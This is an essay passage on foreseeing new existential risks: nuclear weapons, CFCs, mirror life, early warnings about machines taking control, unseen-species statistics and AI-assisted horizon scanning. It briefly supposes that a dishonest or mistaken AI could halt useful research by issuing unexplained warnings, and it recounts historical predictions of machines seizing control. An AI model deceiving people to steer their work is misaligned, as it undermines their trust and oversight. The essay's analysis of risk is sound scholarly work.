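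Deutsch's argument is weaker on timing. A soluble problem can still kill everyone before anyone solves it. People have had decades to develop alternatives to fossil fuels, but the physicists at Castle Bravo learned of their mistake only when the bomb exploded. Deutsch accepts that success isn't guaranteed. He claims that the laws of physics don't make failure inevitable, which leaves open how likely people are to succeed.

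He and Bostrom agree more than their tone suggests. Both think permanent stagnation would be a disaster, and Bostrom's hypothesis allows for a civilisation that changes its institutions in time. They mainly disagree about whether a society can control dangerous inventions without losing the freedom it needs to solve problems.

### New dangers, certain catastrophe and surprise

New risks could keep appearing forever without making catastrophe inevitable. If each century brought a new danger half as likely to cause catastrophe as the last, the combined chance of catastrophe would stay below 100%. Catastrophe could also become inevitable without any new danger, if people kept the same nuclear arsenals forever with the same yearly chance of using them.

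The history of technology supports fairly well the claim that progress will create new existential risks. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens both appeared after 1900, and it would be surprising if people had already found every way to cause a disaster. The claim that catastrophe is inevitable needs much more support, because it requires the hazards to keep adding up without limit, and no one has evidence about how they will behave after this century.

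Whether anyone can foresee the dangers is a separate question. People can foresee a danger and still be destroyed by it because they can't agree to avoid it, as in Bostrom's arms race. General protections, such as stores of food and good hospital ventilation, may limit the harm from a danger nobody foresaw, if they happen to work against it. In the simple version of Bostrom's urn, nobody knows a ball's colour before drawing it, but he points out that the balls might have different textures, which would give people clues to their colour.

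Nielsen points out that people can't list the dangers only a superintelligence could discover, because if they can describe a path to catastrophe in detail, finding it didn't require superhuman intelligence. Their failure to list such dangers is therefore not evidence that none exist.

A superintelligence might be able to list new existential risks, but foreseeing a recipe for ruin in full detail would mean having the recipe. It would then face a version of Szilard's problem in Bostrom's story. A vague warning might not persuade anyone to stop their research, but researchers could learn how to build the weapon from a warning detailed enough to convince them.

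## Whether new dangers can be seen in advance

People can sometimes anticipate new dangers, but they can't count on a warning. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel three decades before anyone built one, but companies sold the chemicals that damage the ozone layer for more than forty years before anyone realised the danger. Even when a warning comes early, people at the time may have little reason to believe it.

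### From a novel to Hiroshima

Wells published *The World Set Free* in 1914. He had read a popular book by the chemist Frederick Soddy, which explained that radioactive atoms hold huge amounts of energy and that nobody knew how to release it quickly. In the novel, a scientist solves this problem in 1933, and aircraft later drop "atomic bombs" that go on exploding for weeks.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. In London, Szilard, who had read Wells's novel the year before, saw a newspaper report of the speech and found it irritating. Soon afterwards he thought of the chain reaction, but he didn't know which element could sustain one. Chemists in Berlin found it by accident in December 1938, when they split the uranium atom. The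 United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945.

Wells described atomic bombs 31 years before they first caused harm, Szilard had his idea 12 years before, and fission was discovered less than seven years before. The later warnings were far more useful. Nobody could have done much about atomic bombs in 1914, but by 1939 Szilard and Albert Einstein could tell President Roosevelt which material mattered, how it might explode and, as Nielsen notes, how German trade policy was relevant.

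Some well-informed people still didn't believe an atomic bomb would work. Admiral William Leahy, the wartime president's chief of staff, said that the bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen defends him as technically competent, since he had taught physics and chemistry. To anyone who hadn't followed recent physics, it seemed impossible that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. Leahy was relying on a base rate from ordinary explosives.

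### Forty years of use before a warning

Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928 to replace refrigerator gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1930 Midgley showed an audience that the new gas was neither poisonous nor flammable by breathing it in and blowing out a candle with it. Manufacturers later also used CFCs in spray cans.

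In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the stability which made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart. This releases chlorine, and each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. A year earlier James Lovelock, the first person to measure CFCs in the open air, had written that they posed no conceivable hazard.

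Molina and Rowland expected the ozone layer to thin gradually. They did not predict the hole that opens over Antarctica each spring, which British scientists reported in 1985. Governments agreed to limit CFCs two years later.

People were also lucky that industry had chosen chlorine compounds rather than bromine compounds. The atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone much more efficiently than chlorine. If industry had used bromine, he thought, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, before scientists knew what to look for.

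### A warning about machines from 1863

The English writer Samuel Butler warned about intelligent machines before electric light was common. In *Darwin among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, he argued that machines were evolving faster than living things and would one day rule over people, and he called for every machine to be destroyed immediately.

Alan Turing cited Butler in 1951, when he said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at everything, including designing machines, builds a still better one. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge named human extinction as a possible result.

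Burden et al. (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, call nearly all work on the dangers of advanced AI before 2000 extremely speculative. The astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", and Burden et al. find his scepticism reasonable because nobody yet had a formal theory or relevant observations. Some later warnings came from people who had wanted to build the technology. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, founded an institute in 2000 to create advanced AI for humanity's benefit, but the institute later shifted to studying the dangers.

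No one can yet say how far ahead Butler's warning came, because machines haven't taken control and people still disagree about what it would take for them to do so. The warning may prove to be a false alarm. If machines do take control, it will have come more than 160 years ahead, though it included no advice that people were likely to follow.

### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things mostly use one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody can make yet, would use the opposite forms, so immune systems might not recognise it and predators might not be able to eat it. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread around the world and kill people, animals and plants.

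Ornes (2026), in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, traces the history of the warning about mirror life. After a team reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out that an escaped mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life. Biologists didn't take this seriously at the time because the technology seemed remote. In 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ideas to an American government funder, and they recommended mirror bacteria as an exciting project. John Glass, who attended, recalls that the group included no immunologist or infectious disease specialist.

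Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began to investigate the risk with money from Open Philanthropy. In February 2022 he described his worries to the microbiologist David Relman, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman, also hoping for this, consulted ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists. None of them could reassure him, and "something about it was new to every person".

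Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) published the warning in *Science* as *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 scientists included several who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had begun as sceptics. They judged the technology to be at least a decade away, and two of them estimated 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The group argued that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed that they weren't extraordinarily dangerous.

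Institutions have responded fairly quickly. By April 2025, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent mirror life, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's March 2026 brief, *Mirror Life*, called the risks "extraordinarily high". In July the United States listed the creation of mirror organisms as research that federal money may not support (ASPR, *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy*, 2026). The policy should take effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today (2026).

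These measures leave large gaps. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* points out that no binding global ban exists and that many of the funding rules don't cover private money. The main British research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*.

Some scientists think the warning is exaggerated. Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules at Westlake University in China, told Ornes that mirror organisms are far beyond present science. He and others think it is too soon for a broad moratorium on the early research, which could lead to new medicines. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas ranks the danger at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity. Other critics note that some carbohydrates occur in both mirror-image forms, even in pathogens, and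 that immune systems recognise both. Experiments on individual molecules could reduce the uncertainty, but a complete test would require making the organism.

### Comparing the lead times

| Danger | First description | First means | First harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1914 in fiction, 1933 as a mechanism | Fission, 1938 | 1945 |
| Ozone loss from CFCs | 1974 | CFCs, 1928 | Around 1980 |
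| Machines taking control | 1863 | Disputed | None so far |
| Mirror life | Early 1990s in passing, 2024 in detail | 2034 to 2054, if the estimates are right | None so far |

Among warnings that explain the mechanism, the one about nuclear weapons came five years before the first means existed, and the one about mirror life will have come at least ten years before, if the estimates hold. The warning about CFCs came 46 years after they already existed. The longest lead in the table, Butler's, is about a sixth of a thousand years.

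A list like this makes foresight look better than it is, because people remember the warnings that came true. Wells got the date of 1933 in his novel right by luck. He also wrote about Martian invaders, an invisible man and a food that made people grow into giants, and readers in 1914 had no obvious reason to take the atomic bombs more seriously than the Martians.

Scientists have given false alarms too. In 1969 the American scientist F. J. Donahoe warned in the journal *Nature* about polywater, a new form of water that Soviet chemists claimed to have found. He feared that it might turn the rest of the Earth's water into polywater and leave the planet like Venus. Polywater turned out to be ordinary water with impurities.

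A warning that leads people to prevent a danger can look like a mistake, because the danger never appears. If nobody ever creates mirror life, historians may not be able to tell whether the 2024 warning about it was right.

A fair test would take everything people had described as a danger by some date, such as 1930, and measure what proportion of later dangers were on the list and what proportion of the list turned out to be real. A science fiction library might do well on the first measure and very badly on the second. A superintelligence that listed a million possible catastrophes would have the same problem unless it could also say which were likely.

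### Putting a number on the unseen

Statisticians can sometimes estimate how likely a surprise is without knowing what it will be. Turing and Good developed the basic method while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind as

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

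The word "bananas" has seven letters, and only *b* and *s* appear just once. Each of these two would have been new to someone who had seen only the other six letters. Good and Turing's method therefore gives a 2/7 chance, or about 29%, that another letter from the same source will be new.

Suppose a historian lists 50 technological disasters and sorts them into kinds, such as dam failures and chemical leaks. If six kinds appear only once, the chance that the next disaster will be of a new kind is about 6/50, or 12%. This estimate depends on how she sorts the disasters. If she counts each leaked chemical as a separate kind, many more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise.

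Looking further ahead is harder. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet returned from two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya and asked how many new species he would catch in another two years. He had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on. Let *t* be the number of new observations divided by the number of old ones, and let *N₁*, *N₂* and *N₃* be the number of species caught once, twice and three times. In 1956 Good and George Toulmin gave the formula

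new species ≈ t × N₁ − t² × N₂ + t³ × N₃ − …

For another two years, *t* is 1, and Corbet's table gives 118 − 74 + 44 − … = 75 new species. For another four years, *t* is 2, and the result is 8,388, which is absurd because the table contains only 435 species. The powers of *t* grow so fast that small chance variations in the counts for common species dominate the sum.

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, fixed this by giving the later terms less weight. They proved that their estimates work for values of *t* up to roughly the logarithm of *n*, the number of observations so far, and that no method can do much better in general. Their guarantee is that the squared error, measured against the largest possible number of new kinds, shrinks in proportion to

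n^(−1/t)

Always guessing half the largest possible number gives an error of at most 0.25 on this scale. With a million observations, the expression is 0.001 when *t* is 2, but it reaches 0.25 when *t* is about 10. A thousand times as many observations would raise that limit only from 10 to 15, so, as in chaotic systems, far more data extends the horizon only slightly. These figures are approximate because the theorem leaves out a constant.

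All of these methods assume that the new observations come from the same source as the old ones. That is reasonable for butterflies in the same forest two years later, but technology changes the source. In 1900 the chance of a nuclear accident was zero, and no list of earlier disasters contained any information about when that would change. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so for those Good and Turing's formula gives zero divided by zero.

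### Ord's one in thirty

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an unforeseen man-made risk at about 1 in 30 over the next century. That is about a fifth of his total of 1 in 6, and more than thirty times his figure for nuclear war.

Ord's number is a judgment, and he says his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. He argues that leading scientists asked in 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years would have missed most of the ones in his book, and that a similar list today probably misses some too. If the risk stayed the same every century, his number would give a 71% chance of getting through a thousand years without such a catastrophe. With a factor of three either way, the chance ranges from 35% to 89%.

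His example from 1930 shows that experts overlook dangers, but it is weaker evidence that nobody has thought of those dangers. By 1930 Butler had described machines taking over and Wells had described atomic bombs. Wells had also published a story in 1894 about an anarchist who steals what he believes are cholera germs to poison London's water. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that burning coal would warm the planet, though he expected people to benefit. CFCs are a better example of a danger that nobody had described. Some of the dangers that experts overlook today may therefore already be described in old novels and neglected papers, where an AI could look for them.

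### Searching for dangers before anyone builds them

A superintelligence could work out what a proposed technology might do and warn people before they built it. The history of mirror life suggests that this would help. The relevant facts about immunity and chemistry were spread across different fields for about thirty years, and chemists and biologists didn't know how far each other's work had progressed. People already organise searches of this kind, such as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Horizon Scanning 2026*, which drew on 192 scientists and technologists. But an AI that had read everything in every field would be less likely than such a group to miss a connection because the right specialist wasn't involved.

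To foresee a new danger, a superintelligence would still need facts that somebody had measured. By the mid-1930s chemists knew that chlorine could destroy ozone, so a superintelligence might well have foreseen the general danger of CFCs. But the Antarctic ozone hole also depends on reactions on the surface of ice clouds, and nobody had studied those reactions at the time. To foresee the hole, it would have had to suspect them and ask for experiments.

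The search also has no clear end. Suppose there are 1,000 basic components and any combination of five might be dangerous. An AI that checked a million combinations a second would finish in about three months, but combinations of ten would take it more than eight billion years. A clever searcher could use general laws to skip most of these, just as engineers reject perpetual motion machines without examining each design. But it could do this only for dangers it knew how to rule out.

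Some of the search's findings would themselves be hazardous. Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that true information causes harm when it spreads. Early in 1939 Szilard asked other physicists to keep their results on chain reactions secret, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published theirs anyway. American journals later stopped printing such work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the absence of new papers, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

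A superintelligence could tell people to avoid a line of research without explaining why. They would then have to trust it, and a mistaken or dishonest AI could stop useful work in the same way. The mirror life scientists chose instead to publish their concerns. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) supports openness in that case because the materials and skills are available worldwide and secrecy would make countries suspicious of each other. That reasoning may not hold for a danger that is cheap and easy to create.

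Computer searches can also create risks that nobody is looking for. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the American policy sets up a group to monitor work that combines AI and biology, including research done entirely by computer. The policy doesn't ban AI in hazardous projects.

The biggest difficulty may be speed, because an AI that can find dangers can also speed up invention. Forethought argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and expects this to produce some destructive technologies that nobody has yet concretely anticipated. At ten times the historical speed, the first nuclear bomb test would have come less than eight months after the discovery of fission.

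The American ban on funding mirror life research will take effect about 23 months after the warning in *Science*, well within the decade the scientists expected to have. If research had gone ten times faster but government had not, that decade would have lasted one year and the ban would have come almost a year too late. Research that needs slow physical experiments wouldn't speed up this much, and AI could also help governments act faster. Still, the Straits Times reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, expects a sufficiently powerful AI to shorten the path to mirror bacteria considerably.

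### Protections that need no named danger

Some precautions work even when people misunderstand the danger. London built a new sewer system after the smell of the Thames became unbearable in 1858, when most doctors thought that bad air caused disease. The sewers still helped to end cholera in the city by keeping sewage out of the drinking water. London's last major outbreak, in 1866, was concentrated in an eastern district that the new system didn't yet fully serve.

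Broad monitoring has a similar record. British scientists began measuring ozone at Halley Bay in Antarctica in the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and those routine measurements later revealed the ozone hole. But monitoring finds a danger only after it has begun, so it works best when the harm builds slowly and people can still reverse it. Kalra and colleagues warn that mirror life may give few reliable early signs and that the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain.

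Slower release gives problems time to appear while few people are exposed. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she thought the safety data were poor. Nobody had yet linked it to birth defects. Doctors in Germany and Australia made the link by the end of 1961. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few in the United States. Delay also postpones the benefits of good products, and it doesn't reveal every danger. CFCs would have passed any test on a small group of users, because the damage came from the total amount released and took decades to appear.

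Reserves give people time to recover after something has gone wrong. The seed vault on the Norwegian island of Spitsbergen stores copies of crop seeds from around the world. Researchers made the first withdrawal in 2015, after the Syrian civil war had cut them off from their collection near Aleppo. The world's stored grain would last about 110 days, or roughly 30% of a year, and a few countries hold much of it. It could cover one bad harvest but not several years without sunlight.

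Refuges can protect a few people when everything else fails. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa kept infected ships away, and the territory recorded no deaths from the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship from New Zealand dock and lost about a fifth of its population. The quarantine worked because influenza needs people to carry it and the pandemic eventually passed. A refuge from mirror bacteria might have to stay sealed permanently. A refuge would protect people from a sudden catastrophe only if they were already living in it.

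Developing defences before weapons is the most ambitious of these approaches. Faster vaccine production, for example, would help against many diseases, including ones that nobody has seen. But Adamala and colleagues think that even antibiotics designed to kill mirror bacteria and crops designed to resist them could prevent only a fraction of the harm, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems. Kalra and colleagues therefore treat such defences as limited backups and put most of their effort into preventing anyone from creating mirror bacteria.
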